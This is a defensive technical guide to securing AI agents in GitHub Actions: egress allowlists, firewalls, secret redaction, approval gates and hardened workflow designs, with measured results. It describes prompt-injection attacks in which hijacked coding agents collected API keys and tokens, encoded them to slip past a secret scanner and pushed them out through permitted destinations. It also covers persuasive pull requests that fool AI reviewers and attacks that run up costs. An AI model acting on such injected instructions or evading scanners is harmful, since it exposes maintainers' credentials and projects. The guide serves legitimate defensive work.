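The simplest filter compares the destination IP address of each connection with a list. This works well for a company's own servers, whose addresses rarely change, but badly for public services, which change addresses often and may share one with thousands of unrelated websites.

Rules based on names such as `api.github.com` avoid this problem, but the filter must then determine which name a connection is for. It can control the job's DNS lookups, which turn names into addresses. It can also read the name that a program normally sends unencrypted when it opens an HTTPS connection, but a hostile program can send a permitted name while connecting to a different address.

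A proxy closes this gap because the program sends it a hostname, and the proxy checks the name, looks up the address and makes the connection itself. Many tools use a proxy if an environment variable is set, but a hostile program can ignore the variable. Forcing all traffic through the proxy therefore requires firewall rules that block or redirect every other route. These rules should also cover direct DNS lookups, because a lookup for an invented subdomain can carry data to whoever owns the domain.

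For HTTPS traffic, a proxy can normally read only the hostname, so it can't distinguish the project's repository on github.com from the attacker's. To restrict paths and HTTP methods, it has to decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again, using a certificate that the maintainers have installed on the runner. Method rules alone can't separate Git fetches from pushes, because both use POST requests, and blocking POST on github.com would break an ordinary clone. Inspection also exposes every token in the traffic to the proxy, and programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates fail until someone configures them.

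A filter can monitor traffic or block it. Monitoring records each connection and lets it through, so a stolen credential is already gone by the time a maintainer notices an unfamiliar domain in the log. Monitoring is still a useful first step. StepSecurity, which sells CI security tools, advises its users to start in audit mode, review the policy its software generates from real traffic, and then switch to blocking (Kurmi, 2026, *Harden-Runner Block Mode Now Available for macOS and Windows GitHub-Hosted Runners*).

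Generating a network policy from audit logs works well for builds, which contact much the same servers every time. But an agent chooses its own commands, so a week of logs may miss servers the agent will need later. The policy could also allow an attacker's server if an attack took place during the audit.

### A small allowlist

This step uses StepSecurity's Harden-Runner to restrict a job that needs Anthropic's model, GitHub and the npm registry:

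```yaml
- uses: step-security/harden-runner@v2
  with:
    egress-policy: block
    disable-sudo-and-containers: true
    allowed-endpoints: >
      api.anthropic.com:443
      api.github.com:443
      github.com:443
      registry.npmjs.org:443
```

The filter has to be the first step in the job, because it can't restrict anything that runs before it. A real job usually needs a few more allowlist entries. For instance, agent actions often download their own software when they start, and GitHub serves release files from a separate domain. An audit run will reveal most of the missing entries.

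GitHub Agentic Workflows uses named bundles of domains to shorten the list:

```yaml
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
    - node
```

Here `defaults` covers basic infrastructure such as certificate checks, and `node` covers npm and related sites. Bundles reduce upkeep but may allow more sites than the agent needs.

Wildcards in an allowlist can admit addresses that an attacker controls. GitHub stores artifacts and logs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so allowlists for self-hosted runners often include every address ending in `blob.core.windows.net`. Any Azure customer can create such an address. According to GitHub, Agentic Workflows rejects wildcard domains in its strict mode.

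### Where the three firewalls enforce the list

A program with administrator rights can change the firewall rules on its own machine, and jobs on GitHub's standard runners can usually get those rights. The strength of a filter therefore depends on where it runs:

| Firewall | Where it enforces | What administrator rights could undo | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Workflows firewall | In a separate container on the runner | Nothing from inside the agent's container, unless the attacker escapes it; everything from the runner itself | Generally available |
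| Harden-Runner | On the same machine as the job | Potentially everything | Available for Linux, macOS and Windows |
| GitHub's firewall for hosted runners | Outside the runner's virtual machine | Nothing, by design | Apparently not yet in preview |

The firewall in Agentic Workflows puts the agent on a private Docker network and redirects its web traffic to Squid, a proxy program, in another container. Before starting the agent, the setup program drops its permission to change the redirection. Even an attacker with administrator rights inside the agent's container would therefore have to break out of that container to remove the filter.

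This firewall became available on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans when Agentic Workflows left preview. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) gives the date as 28 October. The firewall filters outbound traffic from the agent and its tool servers. Steps that run outside their containers keep the runner's open network access, so a setup step that installs a malicious package can still send data anywhere.

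Harden-Runner covers the whole job, including its setup steps. But it runs on the machine it protects, so a program with administrator rights could stop it or change its rules. On Linux, the `disable-sudo-and-containers` line in the example removes the usual ways to get those rights, including access to Docker. It also breaks any later step that installs system packages or uses Docker.

Harden-Runner could only monitor traffic on macOS and Windows runners until version 2.20.0 added blocking in July 2026. Few triage agents need those systems, but Kurmi points out that jobs on them often hold app-signing certificates, which attackers can use to make malware look legitimate.

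Kurmi also cites two campaigns as evidence for blocking. Megalodon took secrets from 5,500 public repositories, and GhostAction stole more than 3,000 secrets. GhostAction is weaker evidence than it looks because it used malicious workflow files, and an attacker who can write a workflow can leave out the Harden-Runner step. A contributor can also remove the step in a fork under plain `pull_request`. The step is more dependable under triggers that take the workflow from the default branch.

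GitHub's planned firewall would remove both weaknesses. It would run outside the virtual machine, where even an attacker with full control of the runner couldn't change it, and organisations would set its policy centrally. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub promised rules for domains, IP ranges, HTTP methods and encryption. A monitoring mode would trace each request to the job, step and command that made it. Rules on methods imply that the firewall will decrypt HTTPS traffic, because HTTPS encrypts the method.

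The roadmap set a target of six to nine months for a public preview, which ends in late December, and GitHub had apparently not launched one by 5 December. GitHub's record on the same roadmap is mixed. The central rules on who can trigger workflows reached preview on schedule in June, but lockfiles, which fix the exact version of each action a workflow uses, took about six and a half months against a target of three to six (GitHub (2026)).

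Since April 2024, organisations have been able to filter traffic outside the runner by placing GitHub-hosted runners in their own Azure virtual network, where their existing firewall rules apply automatically (GitHub (2024)). This suits companies that already manage such a network far better than it suits a volunteer project.

Some companies that rent out runners for GitHub Actions include filtering. Depot's *Use egress filters for GitHub Actions runners* describes rules for addresses, address ranges and hostnames. Depot allows all traffic until the customer changes the default to "Deny". Another provider, Namespace, automatically permits the domains a runner needs to communicate with GitHub (Namespace's *Changelog #16*). It also records each connection and groups the allowed and denied ones by domain (*Changelog #21*), which helps maintainers find out why a job failed.

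### Comment and Control

Guan named his attack "Comment and Control" because GitHub carried both the attacker's instructions and the stolen data. The attacker needed only a GitHub account and permission to open an issue or pull request, and did not need a server. Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

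| Agent | Where the attacker put the instructions | How the credentials got out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | In the job log, as a security finding |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | In a public comment on the issue |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden HTML comment in an issue | In a Git push |

Claude ran shell commands that collected API keys and GitHub tokens, then reported them as flaws in the code. With Gemini, the attacker's comments imitated a trusted part of the prompt and overrode the agent's safety instructions.

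The Copilot attack is the best test of egress filtering because GitHub had given that agent a network firewall. GitHub also removed credentials from the agent's environment and scanned its output for secrets. Guan got past all three protections, according to his account as republished by ThreatCluster. The agent encoded four credentials so the scanner wouldn't detect them, then pushed them to a repository it was allowed to use. The firewall allowed the push because Copilot needs to push code to do its job.

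The vendors accepted the reports and paid Guan $100, $1,337 and $500 respectively. GitHub at first dismissed the Copilot report, then reopened it. VibecodedThis reports in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* that none of the three published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number, the identifier that vulnerability scanners use. A project that had pinned an affected version would therefore have had no automatic warning.

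These were demonstrations without reported success rates, and newer models may resist some of the instructions. That wouldn't make the firewall more effective, though, because any agent that can reach GitHub and write to it could still send data out the same way. GitHub's threat model for Agentic Workflows includes the risk of an agent encoding secrets in issues, pull requests and comments.

Maintainers can narrow this route by filtering the agent's traffic separately from the rest of the job's. If an earlier step saves the proposed change as a file and a write job posts the result, the agent's container may need to reach only the model provider. A filter for the whole machine can't be that strict, because the runner has to send logs and results to GitHub. The agent's answer still leaves through the write job, so that job has to limit what it posts.

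Giving the workflow a read-only token doesn't stop the agent from sending data out through GitHub. The attacker can include their own GitHub token in the injected text, and the agent can use it to push data to the attacker's repository. The project's permissions don't apply to that token, and a filter that checks only hostnames can't distinguish the push from an ordinary connection to github.com.

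### Registries and model providers

The same trick works with any permitted service where an attacker can have an account. On npm, uploads and downloads use the same hostname, so an allowlist that lets the agent install packages also lets it publish one containing stolen data, using a token the attacker supplies. PyPI accepts uploads at a separate hostname, which maintainers can leave off the list. For npm, they need a proxy that inspects traffic and permits only downloads, or a separate job that installs the packages before the agent starts.

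An allowlist that permits npm or GitHub also would not stop an agent from installing a malicious package hosted there, as Claude did in the Clinejection test.

In October 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a "package firewall", which is separate from the planned firewall for runners. It checks packages before they reach a runner or a coding agent, and can block those that have malware alerts or were published too recently. It covers only npm packages and is limited to customers on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan. It works only if the machine sends its package requests to the firewall, so an egress filter can support it by blocking direct access to the public registry.

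Data can also leave through the model provider's API. Any secrets in the prompt go to the project's own account, where an outsider can't normally read them. The greater risk is that the agent uploads a file to the provider with the attacker's API key. A credential proxy that always substitutes the project's key should prevent this, as long as the agent can't reach the provider directly.

A model provider's web search or page-fetching tool can bypass the runner's filter because the provider's servers make the request, and the runner's only traffic is to the model. If the model can choose the address, it can include a secret in the URL. Maintainers should turn such tools off for agents that read outsiders' text, or restrict which domains the tools can reach in the provider's settings.

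### What secret redaction adds

Secret redaction searches text for credentials and removes them before anyone else can read the text. GitHub redacts stored secrets from job logs, and Agentic Workflows also redacts secrets from the agent's output before the write stage. Redaction works well against accidents, such as an agent including a configuration file in a bug report, and against attacks that copy a key unchanged.

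A filter that looks for secrets fails once the attacker changes their form. GitHub's security researchers pointed out this weakness in 2021, according to Houwing, and encoding the tokens was enough in the Copilot attack. A better filter could decode common formats, but an agent can follow instructions to invent a new one, such as spelling a key out as a list of words. Log redaction also works only for secrets GitHub knows about, so if a job obtains a temporary cloud credential while it runs, the workflow has to register that value for masking.

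The link check in Agentic Workflows guards against a related leak, in which a reader clicks a link whose address contains a secret and so sends the secret to the site's owner. The check and the firewall both use the list of approved domains in the `network` setting, so adding a site for the agent to download from also permits links to that site.

### What an allowlist costs to maintain

An allowlist breaks jobs when the domains they need change. A package registry may move its downloads to a new domain, or a dependency update may add an install script that fetches a file from another one. The job then fails even though nobody has changed the project's code. Outside contributors see the failure first and usually can't fix it, because only maintainers can change the list.

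A build that can't download a file usually stops with an error, but an agent that can't open a page of documentation may guess what the page contains and post a confident review. Maintainers should check the log of blocked requests when an agent's answers get worse, even if every run succeeded.

Each addition to the allowlist also weakens the filter a little. Maintainers under pressure to fix a job may allow a whole cloud storage domain when one address would do, and entries tend to stay on the list after the project stops needing them. Giving each job its own list keeps the agent from reaching destinations that only the release job uses, but maintainers then have more lists to update.

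An agent that labels issues or reviews a diff needs to connect to few destinations, so a strict allowlist causes little trouble. An allowlist works poorly for an agent that has to check links in the documentation or research a bug in someone else's library, because nobody can list the necessary sites in advance. A separate job without secrets can fetch the pages and save them as files, but the agent then can't follow links it finds while reading. An agent that needs open web access should run with no secrets or private data within its reach.

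## How much does each control reduce exposure, and at what cost?

A few simple settings can block most credential theft through pull requests, with little harm to ordinary reviews. They do much less to stop attackers from manipulating the agent's decisions or running up the project's model bill. The best evidence comes from Isbarov and colleagues, who compared several controls on real GitHub workflows. They did not score approval gates, separate write jobs or egress filters, so the figures for those come from experiments in other settings.

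### GitInject's test of defences

Isbarov and colleagues ran nine pull-request attacks against an undefended workflow and seven defended ones. Four of the attacks steal a credential, four make a reviewer overlook or approve a flaw, and one runs up the model bill. The researchers also gave the agents five ordinary tasks: finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests, recognising a false alarm about a secret, checking a security fix and spotting outdated documentation. They ran every attack and task five times under each configuration.

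| Configuration | Attacks that worked | Tasks completed | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Everything |
| `persist-credentials: false` | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Four attacks on judgement, theft of Google's API key, the cost attack |
| Tool restriction | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Four attacks on judgement, the cost attack |
| Removing `.md` files | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Both attacks in the pull request description, the cost attack |
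| Author filter | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Nothing in this suite |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Everything, but the agent can't merge |
| First three measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | One attack on judgement, the cost attack |
| Those three plus the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | Nothing in this suite |

The `persist-credentials: false` setting stopped the three attacks that relied on the token that the checkout action leaves on disk. It didn't protect Google's API key, which the action never handles. Reviewing a change doesn't require a stored Git credential, so the workflows lost no functionality.

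Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four credential thefts, but it also broke the one ordinary task that needed a shell. Attacks on the agent's judgement still worked because they don't need a shell.

Removing Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, including three that targeted the agent's judgement and that tool restriction had not stopped. Loading guidance from the base branch should give similar protection and still let the agent review documentation, but the researchers didn't test that.

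Tool restriction and file removal each broke one task, and combining them also broke only one, presumably because both broke the same task. A project that uses its agent for a wider range of work could lose more tasks.

All nine attacks came from accounts outside the trusted list, so the author filter blocked them before the agent started. It would not stop a hostile guidance file that a maintainer had already merged. With this filter, a project that gets most of its pull requests from strangers would lose most of its automatic reviews.

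The advisory-only result understates the benefit of removing the agent's permission to merge. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked a credential, missed the flaw or ran up the bill, and removing that permission prevents none of these. But it limits the damage from a misleading review, because a person still has to decide whether to merge the change.

Isbarov and colleagues recommend the first three measures together for projects that want automatic review of outside contributions. Every project that uses the checkout action should turn off stored credentials where it can, even if it runs no agent.

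### How far to trust these scores

The nine attacks were selected from ones that had already worked, so the undefended score of nine out of nine doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in general. All nine ran on the model from the main experiment, and the guidance-file attacks failed against some newer models even without added defences. The scores count every attack equally, although a stolen write token can do far more damage than a $1 model bill.

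Five runs are also few. If an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an uncertain rate, is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96.

For five runs, this gives 43.4%. It would take about 73 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 5%.

This uncertainty matters more for some controls than for others. A model that refused a hostile instruction five times could still follow it on the sixth. But an agent can't read a token from the disk if it isn't there, however often the attacker tries, so this kind of protection deserves more confidence than five runs alone would justify.

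How much restricting an agent's tools reduces exposure depends heavily on which tools remain. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) tested 74 attacks on coding agents, assuming the attacker already controlled the agent. A tool allowlist failed to stop 66 of them, and 56 still succeeded when a sandbox for the agent's commands was added. One reason is that a permitted command can have options that write files or start other programs. These tests ran on a Mac, not a CI runner, but they suggest that removing the shell is safer than allowing a list of apparently harmless commands.

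The defence experiment also left out the two attacks that arrived through issues, so its scores apply to pull request reviewers and are little evidence of how well the defences protect triage agents.

### Why the tests need real runners

Isbarov and colleagues compared simulators with live workflows and found that AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attack channels (71.4%) that worked on real runners. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for that rate is wide, from 45% to 88%.

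Many of the misses came from the simulator's imitation shell. When an agent followed an instruction to look for a stored token, the shell returned nothing because no real checkout action had put a token there. The simulator therefore recorded the attack as failed. Its false alarms were attacks that a real sandbox or network restriction blocked.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The other two simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predicted that every attack would fail. They agreed with the live results 79.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo, because 55 of the 69 did fail.

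Simulators can also give misleading results about defences. A simulator that never stores a token would show no benefit from `persist-credentials: false`, the setting that gave the most protection relative to its drawbacks in the experiment. Maintainers can instead copy their workflow to a temporary repository and submit a harmless test instruction from an account without write access. GitInject took one to two minutes to set up each live run. Results can change when GitHub or a vendor updates a component, so maintainers should repeat the test after major upgrades.

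### Other measurements of approval gates

The closest measurement for approval gates comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In one condition, participants saw permission prompts for agent actions that overstepped the task and approved 96 of 238 (40.3%).

If maintainers performed as the participants did, an approval gate would stop about 60% of hostile runs. But the participants judged single actions by an agent, while a maintainer has to judge a whole contribution before the agent starts. The figure is mainly evidence that people approve harmful requests often enough that an approval gate needs other controls behind it.

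In the study's initial sample, participants who wrote their own permission policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on each prompt.

Approval also takes time and attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing agents' activity because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Contributors also have to wait. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review on the company's internal projects was often measured in hours. The wait may be longer on a volunteer project.

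### Other measurements of separate jobs

Several experiments have separated an agent that reads untrusted text from one that can act. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) started with 649 malicious emails that had made a single agent send unauthorised messages. They then split reading and sending between different agents, and tested structured output as a separate defence.

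| Defence | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|
| Structured output from a single agent | 92 of 649 (14.18%) |
| Separate reader and sender | 2 of 649 (0.31%) |
| Both | 0 of 649 |

Separation helped far more than the format did, but injected content still got into 63.7% of the reader's summaries with both defences on. The tests didn't include attacks designed to survive the handover. In a CI workflow, the second job can use ordinary code instead of another agent, which removes the risk of a summary manipulating a second model.

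Strict separation can make an agent useless for harder tasks. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested this on 232 bug-fixing tasks based on real GitHub issues. They added instructions to the issues telling the agent to create or delete a file.

| Design | Bugs fixed | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with full access | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Acting agent receives nothing from the issue | 0% | 0% |
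| Acting agent receives hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% |

The hints came from an agent that could read the issue but couldn't change the code, and a detector checked each hint for prompt injection. An attack the researchers designed to get past this defence succeeded in 11 of the 232 tasks (4.7%). This setup cost about twice as much per task as a single agent.

A stricter handover allows only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to pass the bug type and the relevant files and line numbers to a bug-fixing agent. An attacker can't put a new instruction into these fields, but can still point the agent to the wrong file. The paper's threat model excludes such misleading information.

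Another approach limits the token's permissions separately for each step, which GitHub's own permission system can't do. *Granite* (2025) describes a tool that does this while a workflow runs. The tool reduced the attack surface of jobs with excessive permissions by about 83.3% per job. It slowed steps by 1.9% to 8.5% on average, depending on the type of step. The 83.3% is a reduction in unnecessary access, so it can't be compared with the attack counts in GitInject.

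### Other measurements of egress filtering

Commey's strictest design let only 2 of the 74 attacks succeed, and both hid a secret in traffic to a permitted destination. The Copilot attack exploited the same weakness. The design also controlled files and programs, so the result doesn't show how much its network rules achieved alone. Only four of the seven ordinary workflows in the test were completed under this design.

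Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what such restrictions cost. They ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on 89 command-line tasks. The strictest policy combined a network allowlist, mostly read-only files and the removal of administrator rights. Seven tasks became impossible. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 were still solvable, and found these average success rates:

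| Policy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 72.5% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% |
| All the restrictions | 65.1% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for most of the loss. The network allowlist, the read-only files and a stricter limit on privileges increased the loss by only another 1.8 percentage points. However, successful runs used 26% more tokens under the strictest policy, often because agents had to find another way to get a blocked tool. Network blocks were the most common, and agents usually kept trying after hitting one.

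The drop in success varied widely by task. Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the others. Maintainers can therefore estimate how much the planned restrictions will reduce an agent's success by first running their normal build and test commands under them. The experiment used a list of 205 permitted domains and did not measure how many attacks the list stopped.

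### The bill for hostile pull requests

GitInject's cost attack combines a pull request description of the maximum length with an attempt to get a long reply. The researchers priced this for Claude Opus 4.7, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The description takes about 22,100 tokens, and the test allowed up to 32,000 tokens of output:

- Reading the description once costs 22,100 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $0.11.
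- Writing the longest reply costs 32,000 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $0.80.

This adds up to $0.91, but the actual cost was $1.11 because the agent resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn. The project therefore pays for the description several times, even if the model refuses to write the long reply. A hundred such pull requests would also use about 400 minutes of runner time.

A workflow can reject an oversized description before it calls the model:

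```yaml
- env:
    BODY: ${{ github.event.pull_request.body }}
  run: |
    [ "${#BODY}" -le 8000 ]
```

The input limit alone doesn't help much if the model still writes a very long reply. The table estimates the cost per run, assuming that the description makes up nearly all the input and the number of turns stays the same:

| Limits | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.32 | $1.11 |
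| Description of at most 8,000 characters | $0.04 | $0.84 |
| The same, and at most 4,000 tokens of output | $0.04 | $0.14 |

The size check has to cover the diff and any other text the workflow sends to the model, or an attacker can move the extra text to a part that isn't checked. It also rejects some large but legitimate pull requests, which a maintainer then has to review or approve separately.

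A limit on each reply doesn't limit the whole run. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes attacks in which a malicious tool server draws an agent into a long chain of tool calls. The agent still completes its task, so the user may notice only the higher bill. A project therefore also needs a limit on the number of turns and a timeout for the job.

If these checks fail, a spending limit still caps the loss. At $1.11 per run, a monthly limit of $50 would cover 45 hostile pull requests. If runs on outsiders' contributions have a separate key and budget, the maintainers' own agents stay available after an attacker uses up that limit.

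A separate key also helps against an attack that Isbarov and colleagues proposed but didn't test. An outsider could submit prohibited content repeatedly until the model provider suspended the project's key. Reviews would then fail, and maintainers might mistake the failures for an ordinary CI problem.

### Persuading a reviewer to approve bad code

One attack on the agent's judgement still worked with the three low-effort measures in place, and GitInject tested only a few attacks of this kind. Other researchers have studied AI reviewers in more depth by putting known vulnerabilities back into real projects and trying to get the changes approved. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) does this with persuasive pull request descriptions.

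The persuasion can look like a technical argument. In one case from *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), the description contained a false mathematical proof that nobody could bypass the access check, and the reviewer gave the change ten out of ten for security. In another case, the attacker added a code comment containing the text that the review service CodeRabbit was searching for. CodeRabbit found it there and accepted the change, although the working code was still vulnerable.

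Filters for injected commands may miss attacks that rely on a false argument, because the argument doesn't have to include an instruction to disobey. That study also tested defences that hid the description from the reviewer, and a stricter version that hid the commit message and code comments too. These defences can't remove a misleading change to the code itself.

*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacking agent that reads the reviewer's comments and revises its code in response. The agent submitted changes that reintroduced 159 known vulnerabilities from 132 repositories, with up to five rounds of review and revision for each change. An attack succeeded only if the reviewer approved the change and a working exploit confirmed that the vulnerability was still there.

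In one example, the reviewer found that a file server let people read files in neighbouring directories. The attacker added the check the reviewer had asked for, and the reviewer tested it and approved the change. But the server still followed links to files outside the permitted directory, which left the attacker another way to exploit the same weakness.

Against a Claude Sonnet 5 reviewer, this method succeeded in 20.8% of cases, compared with 8.2% for the best attack that changed only text or comments. Against GPT-5.5, the rates were 15.7% and 1.3%. More detailed reviews helped the attacker:

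| What the attacker learned from the Sonnet 5 review | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Approved or rejected | 19 of 159 (11.9%) |
| The decision and the location of the problem | 25 of 159 (15.7%) |
| The decision, the location and an explanation | 33 of 159 (20.8%) |

The difference between the first and last rows is statistically significant, but neither step between them is significant by itself. When the attacker could also edit the description and reply to the reviewer, the success rate rose to 44.0%. A real contributor can do all of this, so this figure better reflects conditions on a public repository.

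However, the attacker had the advantage of starting with a working exploit for each vulnerability, and when its model refused to take part, the researchers restarted it without using up a round.

Gong and colleagues suggest withholding locations and explanations once a security problem appears. This would also make it harder for honest contributors to fix their code. In SWE-Review, an earlier study they cite, coding agents fixed 21% of correctly rejected patches when given an explanation, but only 8% when given just the verdict. A project could send the details to a maintainer, who would decide what to share.

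### What stronger reviews cost

Gong and colleagues tested five defences on the 33 attacks that had fooled the default Sonnet 5 reviewer:

| Review method | Attacks caught | Total review cost |
|---|---|---|
| Default review | 0 of 33 | $12 |
| Static analysis of the changed files | 20 of 33 | $50 |
| Checking the whole change again each round | 22 of 33 | $53 |
| Checking that the change removes the underlying weakness | 23 of 33 | $52 |
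| Default review with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 of 33 | $96 |
| Running a known exploit before approval | 29 of 33 | $73 |

Asking Sonnet 5 to check the underlying weakness caught more attacks than switching to the stronger model, at just over half the cost. The last method is a benchmark, because a project reviewing a new vulnerability wouldn't have an exploit for it yet. None of the methods, including the default, rejected a genuine fix in 198 reviews, but those reviews covered only 33 different fixes.

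The table probably exaggerates the benefit of the defences. The researchers chose the 33 cases because the default review had failed on them, and they didn't run that review again. A model's output varies from run to run, so a second default review might have caught some of the attacks. They also didn't test whether the new methods would miss attacks that the default had caught.

In *CyberDual* (2026), Sonnet 5 caught 85% of valid attacks and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88%. Running the code seems to help reviewers. In one type of attack, Opus caught about 94% when it ran code and about 70% when it didn't. The difference may be partly because a reviewer that already suspects a problem is more likely to test it. Running the project's existing tests did not help. In most of the reviews that ran them and missed the attack, the tests passed.

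A review agent may miss more flaws if tool restrictions stop it from running code. A project can let the agent run code in an isolated job without secrets or write access, where an attacker who hijacks it can steal little.

A second reviewer may also help. In one part of *CyberDual*, the three reviewers mostly missed different attacks. Across the whole study, fewer than 3% of valid attacks got past every review. But the project has to pay for each extra review, and if it publishes all the comments, an attacker can use them to revise the code.

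## What do hardened versions of three common workflows look like?

The three designs below follow one rule: the more people can start an agent, the less its job should hold.

| | Issue triage | Pull request review | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Anyone | Anyone who opens a pull request | People with write access |
| Most valuable credential in the agent's job | A short-lived token that can only call a model | A model key with a low spending limit | A separate model key |
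| What the write job can change | One of three labels on the new issue | One comment on the pull request | One new branch |

In the outlines, `HASH` stands for the full commit hash of the release a project has chosen. An action's owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, can move a tag such as `v1` to different code, but nobody can change what a hash refers to. However, GitHub accepts a hash even if the commit exists only in a fork of the action, so *Audit Rules*, from the open-source workflow scanner zizmor, advises checking that the commit exists in the action's own repository.

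### Issue triage open to everyone

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]               # no caller check
permissions: {}
jobs:
  analyse:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    timeout-minutes: 5
    permissions:
      models: read                # replaces a stored model key
    outputs:
      label: ${{ steps.model.outputs.response }}
    steps:
      - id: model
        uses: actions/ai-inference@HASH   # returns text, has no tools
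        with:
          prompt: |
            Reply with one word for this issue: bug, docs or question.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            Body: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
  write:
    needs: analyse
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          LABEL: ${{ needs.analyse.outputs.label }}
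          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
        run: |
          case "$LABEL" in
            bug|docs|question)
              gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --repo "$GITHUB_REPOSITORY" --add-label "$LABEL" ;;
            *) echo "No valid label" ;;
          esac
```

GitHub's ai-inference action suits this task because it has no tools and calls the model with the job's own short-lived token. Most of the exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed ran this action, but the fault was in scripts that used the model's reply without checking it.

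With this design, an attacker who controls the model's answer can't run a command or tool, read a private repository or reach another person's issue, and any changes they make on GitHub are limited to three labels. Of the 496 confirmed cases in the study, 307 involved running a shell command or tool and 391 involved changing something on GitHub.

The project accepts that an attacker can mislabel their own issue or use up the model quota by opening many issues. The three labels should therefore trigger no other automation, and someone should still look at unlabelled issues. Contributors see a label soon after they post, or none if the model outputs anything other than one of the three words. They get no personal reply, though the same `case` statement could select from replies the maintainers have written.

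To search the code for a bug's cause, the agent needs tools and the `contents: read` permission. Granting both is riskier than it looks. The maintainers of nnUNet, a medical imaging tool, had to fix a triage workflow that passed issue text to Claude Code Action, and the flaw received a CVE number.

### Automatic review of fork pull requests

```yaml
on:
  pull_request_target:
    types: [opened, synchronize]
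permissions: {}
concurrency:
  group: review-${{ github.event.pull_request.number }}
  cancel-in-progress: true        # a new push cancels the old review
jobs:
  analyse:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    timeout-minutes: 10
    environment: pr-review        # holds only the review key
    permissions:
      contents: read
    outputs:
      review: ${{ steps.codex.outputs.final-message }}
    steps:
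      - uses: actions/checkout@HASH
        with:
          ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.base.sha }}  # trusted guidance
          persist-credentials: false
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          BASE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.base.sha }}
          HEAD: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
        run: |
          gh api -H "Accept: application/vnd.github.diff" \
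            "repos/$GITHUB_REPOSITORY/compare/$BASE...$HEAD" > change.diff
          [ "$(wc -c < change.diff)" -le 100000 ]         # limits the bill
      - id: codex
        uses: openai/codex-action@HASH
        with:
          openai-api-key: ${{ secrets.REVIEW_KEY }}
          allow-users: "*"
          sandbox: read-only
          prompt: List possible problems in the change saved in change.diff.
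  comment:
    needs: analyse
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      pull-requests: write
    steps:
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          REVIEW: ${{ needs.analyse.outputs.review }}
          PR: ${{ github.event.pull_request.number }}
        run: |
          { printf 'Automated comments, not an approval:\n\n'
            printf '%s' "$REVIEW" | tr -d '\r' | head -c 6000 | sed 's/^/    /'
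          } | gh pr comment "$PR" --repo "$GITHUB_REPOSITORY" --body-file -
```

The agent works in a copy of the project's own code and receives the contribution only as a diff, so it doesn't load the contributor's AGENTS.md as guidance. The prompt leaves out the pull request description, which is one place a contributor could put false arguments or oversized text. The last script indents every line of the review by four spaces so that GitHub displays it as a code block, where mentions and links don't work and HTML comments are visible.

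Outside the workflow file, the maintainers have to allow `pull_request_target` for this workflow, because GitHub now blocks it by default in many public repositories. They should also turn off the setting that lets workflows approve pull requests, since the comment job's permission would otherwise include approvals. A successful run means only that the workflow posted a comment, so they shouldn't treat it as a sign that the code is safe.

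GitHub made similar choices for its own AI reviewer. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026), the tool's findings are advisory and can't block a merge. It also skips pull requests from forks, which are the hardest to handle safely. GitHub's documentation, *AI Scan for pull requests*, adds that the scanner uses specialised prompts and ignores instruction files such as CLAUDE.md.

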